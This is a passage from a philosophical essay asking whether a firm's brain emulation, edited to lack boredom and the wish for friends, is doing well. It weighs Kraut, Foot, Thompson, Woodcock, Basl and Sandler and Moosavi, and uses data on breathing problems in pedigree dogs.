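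The firm might have edited the emulation to delight in ruining small businesses with false accusations of fraud. From its first run, the emulation would take great enjoyment in using its reasoning and its knowledge of people this way. Kraut's concession lets him deny that this would be good for the emulation, so a firm does not decide what is good for a mind by choosing its powers. But the firm can also use the concession. The generalisation may have exceptions, and it was drawn from plants, animals and human beings, not edited minds, so perhaps a mind that does well without friends is an exception. Kraut's theory does not tell us how to recognise exceptions.

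Fletcher also objects to Kraut's treatment of pain. Kraut says that when we feel pain and other kinds of distress, our sensory system is disordered from the point of view of our well-being. Fletcher points out that if someone pokes him with a stick and it hurts, his senses are working perfectly. He thinks Kraut has also reversed the explanation. Developmentalism was supposed to explain why people do badly by pointing to their stunted or disordered powers, but here Kraut calls a power disordered because the person is doing badly. Sobel similarly objects that chills and nausea usually result from illness, and that a body that failed to produce them might have something else wrong with it.

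If unpleasant feelings are disorders, the firm cured the accountant of one when it removed her boredom. But if Fletcher and Sobel are right, her boredom in the fourth hour may have shown that an affective power was working well. Their argument about pain is the stronger one, and boredom seems similar, so appealing to Kraut would be an unwise way to defend this part of the edit.

### From powers to experience

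Kraut later changed his view. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017), the lectures behind his book *The Quality of Life* (2018), defends what he calls experientialism, the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences. He holds that pleasure is only one element of a good experience. For example, someone who looks forward to hearing a new orchestra would be deeply disappointed to get the pleasure without the sound.

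Theunissen describes the book as a break with Kraut's earlier view. Using our powers still matters, but only because of the experience it brings. She recounts his example of a person who solves a hard mathematical problem while asleep and remembers nothing on waking. The sleeper has exercised a cognitive power superbly, but Kraut thinks it has done them no good. Development still matters in his account because he believes the best experiences become fully available only when our powers have matured. Losing a power is therefore bad for us if it closes off good experiences.

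The early-stage clause now matters much less. If the worker has the same experiences in all three versions, its present well-being is the same in all three. Jeff McMahan's review of *The Quality of Life* discusses a case in which Kraut draws this kind of conclusion. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented baby. Kraut says that the adult is much worse off than he was, and than he might have been, but is now at the same level of well-being as the baby. Similarly, the late-edited worker had a better year earlier, as an emulation, and the early-edited worker did not, but neither is now doing better than the other.

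We could judge how good the worker's experience is by comparing it with Kraut's example of a three-year-old. She enters a machine that gives her the experience of eating chocolate cake without a break for two years. When she comes out, she has never known anything better, so she chooses the same again, and keeps choosing it. She is fully satisfied, but Kraut thinks she is not living as well as she could, because her experience is so narrow. It would be just as narrow if the cake were real. He says an individual is not "sovereign" about what is good for her, so the worker's satisfaction would not settle the question either.

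Auditing is a more varied experience than eating cake, however. The worker makes conjectures, searches its memory and is surprised when two figures fail to match, and Kraut counts such experiences among the things that enrich a human life. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart claimed that a life of faint pleasure, like an oyster's, could outweigh the best human life if it lasted long enough. Kraut replies that some goods belong to a higher order, and that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. If the worker had only lower goods, running it for ten thousand years would not make up for what it lost, but its intellectual experiences seem too rich to count as lower goods.

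The worker's solitude does not settle the question either, since Kraut defends the value of a life spent alone with music and novels. But a solitary reader still feels pity, dread and amusement on behalf of the characters, and the worker has little occasion for any of these feelings. By Kraut's later standard, the worker seems to live better than the child with the cake but much worse than the accountant.

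The worker would probably disagree, and Kraut's method makes its disagreement hard to dismiss. He thinks our experience of human goods justifies us in ranking them above an oyster's pleasures, even if we cannot explain why they are better. The late-edited worker remembers friends, choir practice and ledgers, and it ranks the ledgers first. We can say the edit distorted its judgement, but then we need some other reason to trust our own ranking. Kraut says philosophical argument has to supplement introspection, which leaves room to overrule the worker, but he offers no argument designed for a judge whose tastes someone has edited.

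Theunissen prefers Kraut's earlier view because she thinks that success matters as well as experience. A novelist who sets out to write something worth reading, and does, has succeeded even if she never learns that readers loved the book. Suppose the auditing firm ran out of clients and kept the worker content with old ledgers under invented names. Experientialism implies that the worker would lose nothing as long as it never noticed, but on Theunissen's view its life would be worse, because it would no longer be protecting anyone from fraud or error.

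McMahan thinks a person's history matters too. He compares a contented adult with dementia to a woman whose genes never allowed her more than simple pleasures, and supposes that their experiences are alike. He believes her life is good for her, but the adult's may be bad for him because it is a degraded condition for someone who was once a rational, autonomous person. The late-edited worker is more like the adult with dementia. The early-edited worker is more like the woman if its life began with its first run, but more like the adult if it is continuing the accountant's life. Neither comparison is close, since the worker can still reason and use language. McMahan also admits that he has no good explanation for why simple contentment is degrading for someone who used to be a person but not for a baby, who will become one.

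Kraut's revision also loosens the connection between a being's welfare and its kind. McMahan quotes his claim that a pleasure does not change in value merely because a different sort of creature feels it. If the same is true of other experiences, the worker's life is equally good for it whether it is human or an auditing mind. But Kraut also writes that a life with only an oyster's pleasures is not "the sort of life that a human being should have", and that there is good reason to hope to die rather than be reduced to it. McMahan finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Applying the remark to the worker's narrower life would first require showing that the worker is a human being.

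## What makes an individual a member of one kind and not another

Kraut's remark about the life a human being should have applies to the edited worker only if the worker is a human being. Foot and Thompson likewise need to know the worker's life form before they can judge it. A naturalist who keeps studying a jellyfish will usually find out which life form it is, but we may not find out what the worker is however long we look. Its kind might depend on what it came from, how it is organised now, what is typical of the population around it, or how it understands itself.

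### Descent

The most familiar rule is that an individual belongs to its parents' kind. The best argument for it is that it separates an animal's kind from its condition. A kitten born with three legs is a cat because its mother was a cat, and that is why we can say it is missing a leg. Many biologists also think of a species as a branch of the tree of life, so an animal on another planet could match a tiger gene for gene and still not be a tiger.

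Thompson accepts a similar consequence. Philosophers sometimes imagine creatures exactly like us on a planet that developed independently of Earth but became just like it. Thompson thinks these "twin humans" have a different life form from ours, just as their languages are different from ours even if every word sounds and works the same. The difference would hardly matter to a doctor, because the natural history of twin humans would match ours exactly, and a broken leg would be a defect in both.

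Twin humans have parents and a natural history of their own, but Donald Davidson's Swampman, from a 1987 paper, has neither. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson used the case to argue that thought and meaning depend on a person's history. He concluded that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, because it has never met anyone before.

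Suppose Swampman breaks his leg. By the rule of descent, he belongs to no kind, human or otherwise, because he has no ancestors, so there is no standard by which his leg is defective. Yet he limps, and a surgeon could set the leg without knowing how he came to exist. It is hard to believe that the surgeon would be wrong to treat it as a broken human leg.

A follower of Thompson could deny that Swampman bears a life form, since Thompson says we know of no way for one to exist in nature without some system of reproduction. But then Swampman could not be thinking, or even be alive, since Thompson holds that both require a life form. Alternatively, the follower could say that Swampman is the first bearer of a new form. Thompson is not sure that a life form must have more than one bearer, as long as others could bear it. But we could not learn what this new form involves from Swampman's ancestry.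 We would have to learn it from how his body works, which would mean using a different rule.

Swampman resembles a human by coincidence, but an emulation resembles the accountant because technicians measured her brain, and if her brain had been different, the emulation would have been different too. Children also resemble their parents because of what their parents were like. But this kind of resemblance isn't enough to make something a descendant, since a plaster cast resembles a hand because of the hand and is not its descendant. Children start out as part of a parent's body, and they inherit genes but not memories. The emulation shares no matter with the accountant, skips childhood, and inherits her memories along with her dislike of the fourth hour of ledger work. In these respects it is more like a later stage of the accountant than like her child. Perhaps someone can be human either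 by being born to human parents or by continuing a human life.

We can't settle this by asking whether scanning is reproduction, because for Thompson what counts as reproduction depends on the life form, as it did with the dividing cells. Scanning has never been part of how human beings reproduce, but neither was fertilisation in a laboratory dish until the 1970s, and nobody doubts that the resulting children are human.

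If scanning counts as descent, the worker is human after either the late edit or the early edit, because neither changes what the worker came from. The late edit is like an injury and the early one like a mutation. The edited line is less clear. If descent alone determined kind, ducks and oaks would be the same kind, since both descend from the same early cells. So branches must separate somewhere, and a hundred thousand workers who come only from other edited workers look more like a separate branch than one worker does. If scanning does not count as descent, no emulation is human, including the one that spent a year missing the choir, so the edit cannot have taken the worker out of humanity.

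### Present organisation

The surgeon's treatment of Swampman suggests that an individual belongs to the kind whose organisation it now has, where organisation means its parts and capacities and how they work together. By this rule, Swampman is human. The rule also fits the altered tiger that can do philosophy, since Groll and Lott refuse to call it a tiger even though it started as one.

If an individual had to match its kind exactly, no member of a kind could be defective, and the tripod cat would not be a cat. So the rule has to allow approximate matches and specify which similarities count. Suppose the edit altered one connection in ten thousand. Two ways of comparing how the minds are organised then give very different results. The worker is 99.99 per cent the same as the accountant's unedited emulation if we count connections, but the two have almost nothing in common if we compare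 how they would spend a free afternoon.

Thompson gives a deeper reason for doubt. He argues that we cannot describe an organism's organisation, or even say where the organism begins and ends, without already having some kind in mind. Unless the jellyfish expert has some idea of the animal's life form, she cannot rule out that its tentacles are parasites, tumours or waste it has not yet shed. The worker presents the same difficulty, because its wiring diagram would be the same whether it is human or an auditing mind. If it is human, the circuits that hold the sister's phone number belong to a system for keeping up with people, and that system has lost the part that made it run. If it is an auditing mind, those circuits are a trace of how it began, like a navel.

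One possible test is how easily someone could undo the edit. If boredom and the wish for company both returned when a technician reversed one setting, we would naturally describe the worker as a human mind with something blocked. That description would fit less well if the edit had rebuilt so much that reversing the setting produced a mind that wanted company but could no longer follow a conversation. This test gives us something to measure, but it is not neutral between the two verdicts, because someone who thinks the worker is an auditing mind can say that the technician has damaged a healthy one.

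The worker functions identically in the late edit, the early edit and the edited line, so its organisation, and therefore its kind, is the same in all three. This gives the rule an advantage over the reading of Kraut on which a copy of the late-edited worker flourished while the original did not. But the rule does not determine whether the kind is human, and anyone who thinks the late edit is worse than the early one needs a reason other than a difference in kind.

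### What is typical at a time

A third rule is based on the individual's population and allows for that population to change. In *Changing Our Nature*, Congdon (2023) cites Foot's remark in *Natural Goodness* (p. 29) that a natural history is true of a species "at a given historical time". Foot adds that we can make such judgements only because the most general features of a species stay fairly stable. Congdon goes further and argues that ethical judgements can be objective even if no substantive part of human nature is permanent, because our needs constrain us whether we like it or not, even if they took many thousands of years to develop.

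He illustrates this with Foot's discussion of promises. She thinks breaking a promise is normally bad because people have to rely on one another and have few other ways to secure their futures. She says this would be different if we could use a mind-control device to determine what other people do later. The firm owns something close to that device. Every worker in the edited line can count on the others to turn up for tomorrow's audit, since none of them wants to do anything else. If the line has a natural history of its own, promising may have little place in it.

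Some of Foot's followers think there must be a limit to such changes. Congdon discusses the philosopher John Hacker-Wright's argument, which starts from the fact that we cannot avoid seeing ourselves as agents who act for reasons. Such agents need prudence, a sense that they can achieve their aims, and a sense that those aims are worthwhile. Children acquire these from carers who are patient, brave and able to control their own desires, so he concludes that human beings will always need certain virtues. Congdon replies that our ideas of a decent upbringing come from our own upbringing and therefore have a history too. The edited line raises another difficulty for Hacker-Wright. His argument may show what beings who grow up need, but the line's workers start out as adults with all three qualities, and none of them will ever have to raise a child.

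Groll and Lott give examples that count against the view that an individual's kind and standard come from whatever is typical of its population now. They think the small-brained birds of Chernobyl would still be stunted if radiation had covered the earth, and that if a disease left every living tiger with three legs, each one would be missing a leg. They also imagine a heart defect that ninety per cent of adults have and that makes them nap at three in the afternoon, which they think would still be a defect. But these examples seem to conflict with Foot's remark that a natural history is true only of a species at a time. If she is right, it is not obvious why small brains could not become part of the natural history of birds.

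Groll and Lott accept that selection, mutation and drift change life forms, so they need a way to distinguish a changed life form from one whose members are all damaged. One difference may be that damage has to happen again to each individual. If radiation stunts each bird's brain as it develops, chicks that hatch after the radiation has gone should have ordinary brains. If small brains had instead become hereditary, and the birds did well with them in clean woodland, we would be more willing to call them a new kind of bird.

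On this version of the rule, the late-edited worker is a damaged human, because the firm changed an individual that was already living differently. The early-edited worker is probably one too, since it has no population of its own. In the edited line, nobody edits the individual workers. Each copy starts without boredom, much as each emu hatches with small wings, so the line could be a new kind. But heredity is not enough to make a new kind, since haemophilia also runs in families and nobody thinks that people with haemophilia are a separate kind. The birds in clean woodland seemed different because they also got on well. We can't apply that test to the workers without circularity, because we hoped to use their kind to judge whether they are getting on well.

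A simpler problem is that Foot's remark concerns when a natural history is true but leaves open which individuals it is true of. Someone has to decide who is in a population before finding out what is typical of it.

### Reference classes in medicine

The philosopher Christopher Boorse met this problem when he tried to define health without value judgements. In a 1977 paper, he proposed that an organ functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction at least as well as is statistically typical in a reference class, which is an age group of one sex of a species. So a two-year-old is not ill for being infertile, nor is a man for having no womb.

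In 2007 Elselijn Kingma argued that no biological fact makes Boorse's reference class the right one. People also share habits, occupations and inherited conditions, and we can work out what is typical of those groups too. Suppose a man of sixty has smoked forty cigarettes a day since his teens. His lungs work badly for a man of his age, but they may be typical of sixty-year-old men who have smoked that much. The two comparisons are equally sound statistically. If we use the first because we already think a smoker's lungs are unhealthy, our choice of class brings in the value judgement that Boorse wanted to avoid.

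Boorse also requires the members of a reference class to have a uniform functional design, which explains why smokers don't form a class of their own. The sexes have different organs, and children's bodies work differently from adults', but smokers only have damaged versions of the same lungs. This requirement is not much help with the worker, though, because the edited line has a uniform functional design in the most literal sense, and it differs from the design of an unedited emulation. Someone could therefore accept Boorse's account and compare the workers only with one another.

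Suppose we instead compare the worker with all emulations, which include the firm's 100,000 and another 900,000 that are unedited. Only one emulation in ten is free of boredom, so the worker is abnormal. If the owners of the unedited emulations shut down 850,000 of them, two thirds of those left are free of boredom, and the worker has become normal without changing. Foot and Thompson avoid this result because their natural histories are not statistical. But they still have to decide which individuals a natural history describes, and Kingma's question applies to that decision too.

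### Self-interpretation

Unlike jellyfish, people have views about what they are, and Congdon thinks these views help make them what they are. He borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between description and articulation. A description, such as a count of a table's legs, leaves its object unchanged. An articulation puts into words something about ourselves, such as a feeling, and may change it. Two friends who try to say what their friendship means to them may notice things they had missed, and the friendship may mature. They can also get it wrong, for instance by overlooking that one of them is jealous.

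Congdon thinks that only some facts of our natural history depend on how we interpret ourselves. Microbes helped us digest food long before scientists discovered them, but friendship and humiliation depend on what people can feel, which depends partly on the words they have for it. His main example is the struggle over several generations to name the wrongs done to women, with terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape". He argues that this struggle revealed harms that already existed and also helped to create new ways of living well. If he is right, how we interpret ourselves partly determines what a human being needs.

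The edited line might seem able to do the same, since its workers could develop a rich vocabulary for kinds of concentration and discrepancy and come to enjoy things no accountant ever has. Congdon also says that some wrongs would not exist if our whole life form were incapable of humiliation, although an individual who feels nothing can still be wronged. The same reasoning suggests that friendship might not be a good for the line, but that a single human who was edited late and no longer wants friends has still lost something.

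But the edit was not an articulation. Congdon distinguishes changes that come directly from a new way of thinking from changes we make by acting on what we have learned. The edit is of the second kind, as is altering someone's gut microbes. The worker stopped wanting company because the firm changed its circuits, not because the worker found better words for what it cared about.

The worker also cannot settle which kind it belongs to by calling itself human. Thompson suggests that the concept *human*, as ethics uses it, works somewhat like the word "I". It refers to the life form of whoever is thinking, so a Martian could have the same concept and use it to think about Martians. If Thompson is right, the thought "I am human" is true when a human being thinks it and would also be true if an auditing mind thought it, so it is no evidence of which one the worker is.

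Self-interpretation is a plausible rule for deciding an individual's kind only if something limits which interpretations are correct. The late-edited worker spent a year thinking of itself as a human emulation and may or may not still do so. The early-edited worker has the accountant's memories of being human, but could say that they are someone else's. Without a limit on correct interpretations, the firm could move every worker in the line into a new kind by adding a sentence about auditing minds to their instructions, provided the workers believed it.

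### Woodcock's membership objection

Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, argues that Foot's followers have given up the means to set such a limit. He calls this a membership objection because it concerns which individuals a life form's norms apply to. He gives three examples, and thinks Foot's followers can answer the first two only in ways that leave them unable to answer the third.

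The first example is the mutant. Every trait that is now normal in a species was unusual when it first appeared. Meerkats warn one another about predators, but the first to do so were behaving oddly for meerkats of their time. If a natural history is true only at a particular time, those first meerkats seem to have been defective, even though a later meerkat with the same trait is sound. Woodcock thinks it unclear whether Foot had considered such cases. Foot's followers can reply that a life form is not a summary of what biologists observe at any one moment. We need the idea of a life form to make sense of our observations, and we can revise it. For example, an emu with small wings is defective only until we come to see emus as flightless birds.

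Woodcock accepts this reply, although it leaves some awkward cases. A louder alarm call makes a meerkat better at something meerkats already do. But the first vervet monkey with a special call for eagles had found a new way to survive. Foot's followers cannot call that an improvement merely because it helped the monkey survive, since they think each species has its own way of living well.

The second example is intelligent aliens who are much like us. If justice and honesty are norms for us because of human nature, they are not automatically norms for aliens. Foot's followers could say that the same norms apply to every rational agent, but their view would then be Kant's, with an unnecessary theory of human nature attached. Woodcock thinks their better answer is that each species has its own norms of practical reason, and that species that live in similar ways will probably have similar norms.

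The third example is Francis Dolarhyde, the serial killer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*. He believes he is turning into the dragon in a painting by William Blake, and that his victims matter no more than ants or slugs. Foot's followers will want to say he is a deluded human being whose actions are terrible. Woodcock asks what entitles them to say he is human. They can't rely on his genes and anatomy, because they answered the first example by denying that biological facts are decisive. They also can't say that the ability to reason is enough to make him subject to moral norms, since they gave up that claim when they answered the second example.

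These examples produce a trilemma. If plain biological facts determine who belongs to a species and what is normal for it, the first mutants were defective. If the norms come from rational agency, human nature plays no part in setting them. If we define life forms ourselves, and each has its own norms, nothing prevents Dolarhyde from inventing a life form for himself. Woodcock accuses Foot's followers of using the ordinary biological idea of a human being when they discuss people like Dolarhyde, and a self-defined one when biology causes trouble for their view. They could concede that their norms apply only to those who identify as human. But Foot wanted to be able to tell a Nazi that he was wrong, and the Nazi could then escape her criticism by identifying as something else.

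Woodcock expects Foot's followers to reply that we discover life forms through fieldwork, quoting Groll and Lott's remark that we learn what bobcats are by observing bobcats. On this view, Dolarhyde cannot find out what he is by deciding. Foot's followers can add that we rely on specialists, such as trained biologists who study the alpine pika, a small mountain mammal, and that we have no reason to think Dolarhyde is an expert on his own life form. Woodcock doubts that this reply is consistent with all their earlier answers, because it treats observation as authoritative, which they had refused to do when discussing mutants.

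He seems to underestimate a distinction that Groll and Lott make. They think an observer must begin with the idea that an animal has *some* life form, but has to learn which one it is and what it involves. Thompson's jellyfish expert started with that idea and still misidentified her first specimen, so we can bring the idea of a life form to our observations without determining what that form involves. Thompson similarly says that we know some facts about human beings from the inside, but that a Martian with a telescope could discover the same facts. A Martian who watched Dolarhyde would see a man who eats, sleeps, goes to work and, later in the novel, falls in love with a colleague and tries to resist the Dragon for her sake.

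Mutants are also less of a threat than Woodcock suggests, because an unusual trait need not be a defect. Groll and Lott's tough-skinned deer, for example, was unusual but no worse off for it. Foot's followers can therefore treat biological facts as evidence about a life form without holding that every rare trait is bad. The monkey with the eagle call remains a difficult borderline case, but a theory can have such cases without implying that everyone can choose a species.

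However, fieldwork is harder to rely on when the subject is human beings. Moosavi describes critics who cite research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice. Groll and Lott would say that traits such as excessive partiality cannot belong to the human form, because calling them excessive already marks them as defects. Lott holds that science cannot determine how human beings should reason, because what justifies an action is a matter for practical wisdom, not science. Moosavi replies that it is then no longer clear that the standard is part of the natural world. This dispute makes little difference to Dolarhyde, since he is a man according to both science and practical wisdom. It makes more difference to the worker, because a wise human observer is good at recognising the reasons that matter in a human life, and we do not yet know whether the worker's life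 is a human one.

### Mutant or dragon

The worker is more like a mutant than like Dolarhyde, because its wants really did change. Dolarhyde declared himself a dragon, but his needs remained those of a man. The worker may never have thought about what kind of being it is, and even if it sincerely believed it was still the accountant, it wouldn't miss the choir. If the firm simply announces that its workers are auditing minds, the firm is more like Dolarhyde. Whether a maker has more authority to declare what its workers are than Dolarhyde had to declare what he was is a separate question.

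A mutant can count as the first of a new kind when its descendants live in a way that depends on the new trait. Emus, for example, run instead of flying, and their small wings save resources that large ones would waste. Mutations that make a noticeable difference to an animal usually harm it, and most such mutants don't start a new line, so resembling a mutant is not enough to make the worker the first of a new kind. The best argument for treating the edited line as a new kind is that its workers spend their lives on ledgers and can do so happily because they don't get bored. The late-edited worker and the early-edited worker have no such line, so each is like a single small-winged bird in a flock that still flies.

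Woodcock's puzzle about mutants then becomes a puzzle about welfare. Suppose the firm edits the worker on Monday and plans to copy it on Friday. If the copies form a new kind, we may look back on the worker as its first member and conclude that it was doing well all week. If the firm goes bankrupt on Thursday, the same worker was a damaged human all week. Biologists can reasonably wait to see which population founds a species, but it is very hard to believe that how the worker was doing on Tuesday depends on whether the firm was still in business on Friday. Foot's followers could avoid this by holding that the worker remains human until there is an established line of such workers. Then the first worker is doing badly and its hundred-thousandth copy is doing well, even though they think and feel the same things, and the same edit stops being an injury somewhere between them.

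## Whether a maker's purpose can set the standard

We often let a maker's purpose settle what an artefact is. If a cutler makes something to cut bread, it is a bread knife, and a good one if it cuts bread well. The firm made its worker for a purpose, whereas Dolarhyde only declared himself a dragon, which could not make him one. The firm could therefore argue that it has made an auditing mind in the same way as the cutler made a bread knife, so that auditing well is the worker's good.

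### Knives, spades and cars

Turp, in *Goodness* (2016), explains that we can judge an artefact by its kind even if it is the only specimen, because we compare it with a standard, not with other specimens. Some kinds include a standard. A spade is for digging, so anyone who knows what a spade is knows roughly what a good one is like. Mud has no such standard, so a particular patch might suit a brickmaker or a hippopotamus, but it can't be good simply as mud.

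If "auditing mind" is a kind like "spade", the firm has a standard for judging the mind. But something must be at least slightly fit for digging to count as a spade, so a maker can intend to make something of a certain kind and fail. Turp points out that nobody could make a spade out of tofu, and that a good spade left to rust will eventually stop being a spade.

Suppose the firm's edit had no effect, and the emulation was still bored by ledgers and eager to see its friends. If the firm's intention determined the emulation's kind, the emulation would be a defective auditing mind, and its friendships would be symptoms of the defect. It is much more natural to say that the firm tried to make an auditing mind and failed. The firm therefore can't rely on its intention alone, but must also appeal to what the edit did.

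Kraut's discussion of cars in *What Is Good and Why* raises a further problem. He agrees that some things are good or bad for a car, but he thinks this is only because cars serve people. Fresh oil, for example, is good for a car because the owner needs to get to work. The car itself has no flourishing for the oil to promote. Similarly, a steady supply of ledgers might be good for the worker only because it is useful to the firm and its clients.

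We are assuming that the worker, unlike a car, has experiences, so it can have a good of its own. But Kraut's example shows that we can correctly call something good for a thing when only the thing's users benefit. The firm needs some further argument that the worker gains anything by serving the firm's purpose.

### One dog, several standards

Foot thought that judging a person's character was a case of judging a living thing by its life form. Crane and Sandler, in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness* (2017), think this is not quite right. They argue that moral evaluation, the evaluation of plants and animals, and the evaluation of artefacts are three varieties of what they call kind evaluation. In all three, the kind to which we assign a thing informs the standard we use, but the standard for artefacts depends on what designers and users intend and expect, while the standard for plants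 and animals depends on their biological kind. In the moral case, they look for the character traits that best help people achieve human goods and other worthwhile ends in ways they can rationally endorse.

They also think there are several legitimate ways to classify the same organism, depending on our interests and what we are trying to explain. They suggest that we judge guide dogs much as we judge toasters, largely by what we intend them to do. A young Labrador that chases every squirrel it sees is a hopeless guide dog but may be a perfectly healthy dog, and these judgements don't conflict. Similarly, the firm could be right that the worker is an excellent auditing mind, while a follower of Foot is right that it is a badly impaired human being.

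However, we still need to know which standard tells us about the individual's welfare. A vet would not judge the Labrador's welfare by the guide-dog school's entry requirements, because these describe what blind people need from a dog, not what a dog needs. The firm's specification likewise describes what the firm needs from an auditor. If the worker also belongs to some other kind, as the Labrador does, that kind seems a better guide to its welfare. For its specification to set the standard for the worker's welfare, the firm has to show that "auditing mind" is more like "dog" than like "guide dog".

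Crane and Sandler deny that the kinds we use in moral evaluation are biological, partly because they think there could be artificially intelligent moral agents. So the worker might have a duty to report fraud honestly whether or not it is human. But it could fulfill that duty and still have a bad life, because the duty concerns only how it should act.

### Selection by a designer

The firm could find the argument it needs in Basl and Sandler's *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), which is about whether engineered organisms have a good of their own. One of their examples is a bacterium altered to produce the precursor of an antimalarial drug. Neither the bacterium nor a maple tree can feel anything, yet we say that acid rain is bad for maples. Basl and Sandler want to explain how this can be literally true.

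Basl and Sandler rely on the selected-effects account of function, the kind that Millum used against Foot. On this account, a trait is for whatever effect explains why organisms now have it. Nectar, for example, is for attracting pollinators. Basl and Sandler argue that an organism whose parts were selected for their effects is directed towards ends and therefore has a good of its own. On their view, whatever helps it achieve those ends is good for it.

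The maple's traits came from natural selection, while engineers selected some of the bacterium's. Basl and Sandler see no reason why only natural selection could give something a good of its own. It also doesn't matter that people made the organism for their own use. A broken leg is still bad for a dog bred to herd sheep, and alkaline soil is still bad for a blueberry bush bred to bear tastier fruit.

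This reasoning is hard to confine to living things. A wheelbarrow has two handles because someone chose them for what they do, so it seems to have a good of its own too. Basl and Sandler accept this, and suggest that sitting in water would still be bad for our cast-iron pans even if human beings became extinct. They think this is easier to believe once we see that having a good does not by itself give a pan any moral claim on us.

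The edited worker seems to meet Basl and Sandler's conditions. The firm removed boredom because bored auditors stop concentrating, so the worker lacks boredom because of the effect of lacking it, and the same is true of every worker in the edited line. Basl and Sandler also answer the objection that the worker's goals are really the firm's. They imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to give their child a strong desire to be a musician. The goal is hers, even though her parents are the reason she has it. Likewise, the worker's love of auditing could be its own even though the firm put it there.

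But this example supports the view that what the child wants matters, not what her parents intended. If their plan had failed and she had come to love botany instead, nobody would think that music was good for her because her parents had selected her genes for it. Likewise, auditing may be good for the worker because the worker wants to do it, and a desire theorist can explain this without mentioning the firm's purpose.

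Another difficulty with using selection to set the worker's standard is that the worker has been through two kinds of selection. The firm chose the edit, but the rest of the worker's design comes from a human brain, which evolved among people who depended on one another. If the capacity for language spread partly because it helped people live together, then that is part of what the worker's language is for, and the edit frustrates this end. On the selected-effects account, the worker has some ends from evolution and others from the firm, and the account has no rule that the more recent ones take priority.

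The second difficulty is that selection can give different standards to identical minds. Basl and Sandler accept that a flower assembled by chance, as Swampman was, would have no good of its own, although an identical flower grown from a seed would. Suppose a disk fault happened to make the same changes to a second copy of the accountant's scan as the firm made to the first. The two emulations would think and feel the same things when run. But only the firm's worker would have auditing among its selected ends, so we would have to check the maintenance records to tell which was flourishing. Basl and Sandler tolerate such results because they know of no better explanation of how a tree can have a good. That reason is weaker for a mind, because we can also consider what it feels and wants.

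### Functions that benefit somebody else

Boorse objected to an earlier version of this account with the example of a man who kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg because he wants to cause it pain. The fracture is there because of its effect, so causing pain would seem to be the fracture's function. Basl and Sandler reply that an intention and an action are not always enough to create a function. If we use a laptop to hold a door open, it is functioning as a doorstop, but that isn't what the laptop is for. They admit they can't say exactly what else is required.

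Basl and Sandler do accept a variation on Boorse's case. If scientists broke the legs of a group of dogs to study how pain affects the brain, it would be plausible that the purpose of each fracture was to cause pain. This is a serious problem for the firm, because the fracture fulfils its purpose by hurting the dog, which is obviously worse off. So a feature that someone deliberately gives an animal can perform its function perfectly without doing the animal any good. Basl and Sandler could answer that they are explaining the good of things that cannot feel, and that a dog has other interests because it has a mind. But the worker has a mind too, so its selected functions can't be the whole of its good either.

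In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi explains more generally why we cannot infer benefit from function. Eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits when they see, not the eyes. She also uses an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau. A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays because of the backwash, but it is not there in order to create backwash, and it gains nothing by doing so. We cannot conclude from this kind of causal history that anything has benefited.

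Moosavi thinks that when we say something has a function, we assume that its working benefits someone or something. A car makes noise and carries passengers, but we count only carrying passengers as its function because people find that useful. A car's function therefore benefits someone outside the car, while a heart's function benefits the animal that has the heart.

A Merino sheep has some functions that depend on human interests and others that don't. People bred it to have long wool for textiles, but it would still have ends such as survival and growth if there were no people. Moosavi can therefore agree that engineered organisms have a good of their own while denying that artefacts do.

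If the firm and all its clients disappeared, there would be no fraud left to detect, so the firm's purpose in making the worker would be gone, like the textile maker's use for the wool. The worker might still enjoy checking old ledgers, and that enjoyment could still be good for it. But it would be good because of something about the worker, not because the firm had wanted it to audit.

Moosavi's argument doesn't show what else is good for the worker. She says it does not independently establish which things have interests or what those interests are, and it depends on a value-based account of functions that many philosophers of biology reject. A critic who thinks friendship is part of the worker's good, as survival is part of the sheep's, still has to show this. But the firm can't disprove it by pointing out how well the worker does its job.

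### Breed standards

Dog breeders have already tried writing a standard and then breeding animals to fit it. According to *Welfare concerns associated with pedigree dog breeding in the UK*, dogs in conventional British shows must meet written breed standards, which the Kennel Club owns and develops in consultation with breed societies. Most pedigree dogs never enter a show, but many come from breeders who hope to produce show dogs and sell the rest as pets.

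A standard that favours a very short face can make it hard for a dog to breathe. Breeders have shortened the skulls of pugs and bulldogs without reducing the soft tissue inside to match, and this tissue can block the airway. Liu, Troconis and colleagues, in *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* (2017), examined 604 dogs in the UK for the resulting disease. They graded each dog's breathing before and after exercise, from no signs to disease that needed immediate surgery, and classed dogs in the two worst grades as clinically affected. These dogs needed at least some medical attention, such as weight control.

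| Breed | Dogs examined | No signs of the disease | Clinically affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pug | 189 | 4.8% | 64.6% |
| French bulldog | 214 | 10.7% | 58.9% |
| Bulldog | 201 | 10.9% | 51.2% |

These percentages may not be accurate for the breeds as a whole, because the sample consisted of dogs referred by vets, dogs at shows and pets volunteered by their owners. The choice of dogs can make a large difference. In *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, 77 per cent of 810 dogs from several breeds were not clinically affected. Even if the British sample overstates the problem, many of the dogs in it had the shape their breeders wanted and could not breathe well.

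Hardly anyone would say that a pug with a prize-winning face is doing well if it collapses on a warm afternoon, but it would be doing well if the breeders' standard determined what was good for it. Liu and colleagues made some allowance for breed by treating slightly narrowed nostrils as acceptable in these dogs. But they decided whether a dog needed treatment by how it breathed and coped with exercise, not by how closely it matched the breed standard. Nor would anyone call the few pugs with no signs of the disease defective for being unusual.

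The philosopher Clare Palmer, in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (2012), considers a bulldog whose owners look after her well, but who is likely to have bad hips and skin and may struggle to breathe. Studies suggest the dog will live 4.6 to 6.7 years, several years less than the average mixed-breed dog. Palmer shares the common view that breeding such dogs is usually wrong when healthier ones are possible. But she finds it difficult to say that breeding has harmed this bulldog, because a breeder who chose healthier parents would have produced a different dog, and this one would never have existed.

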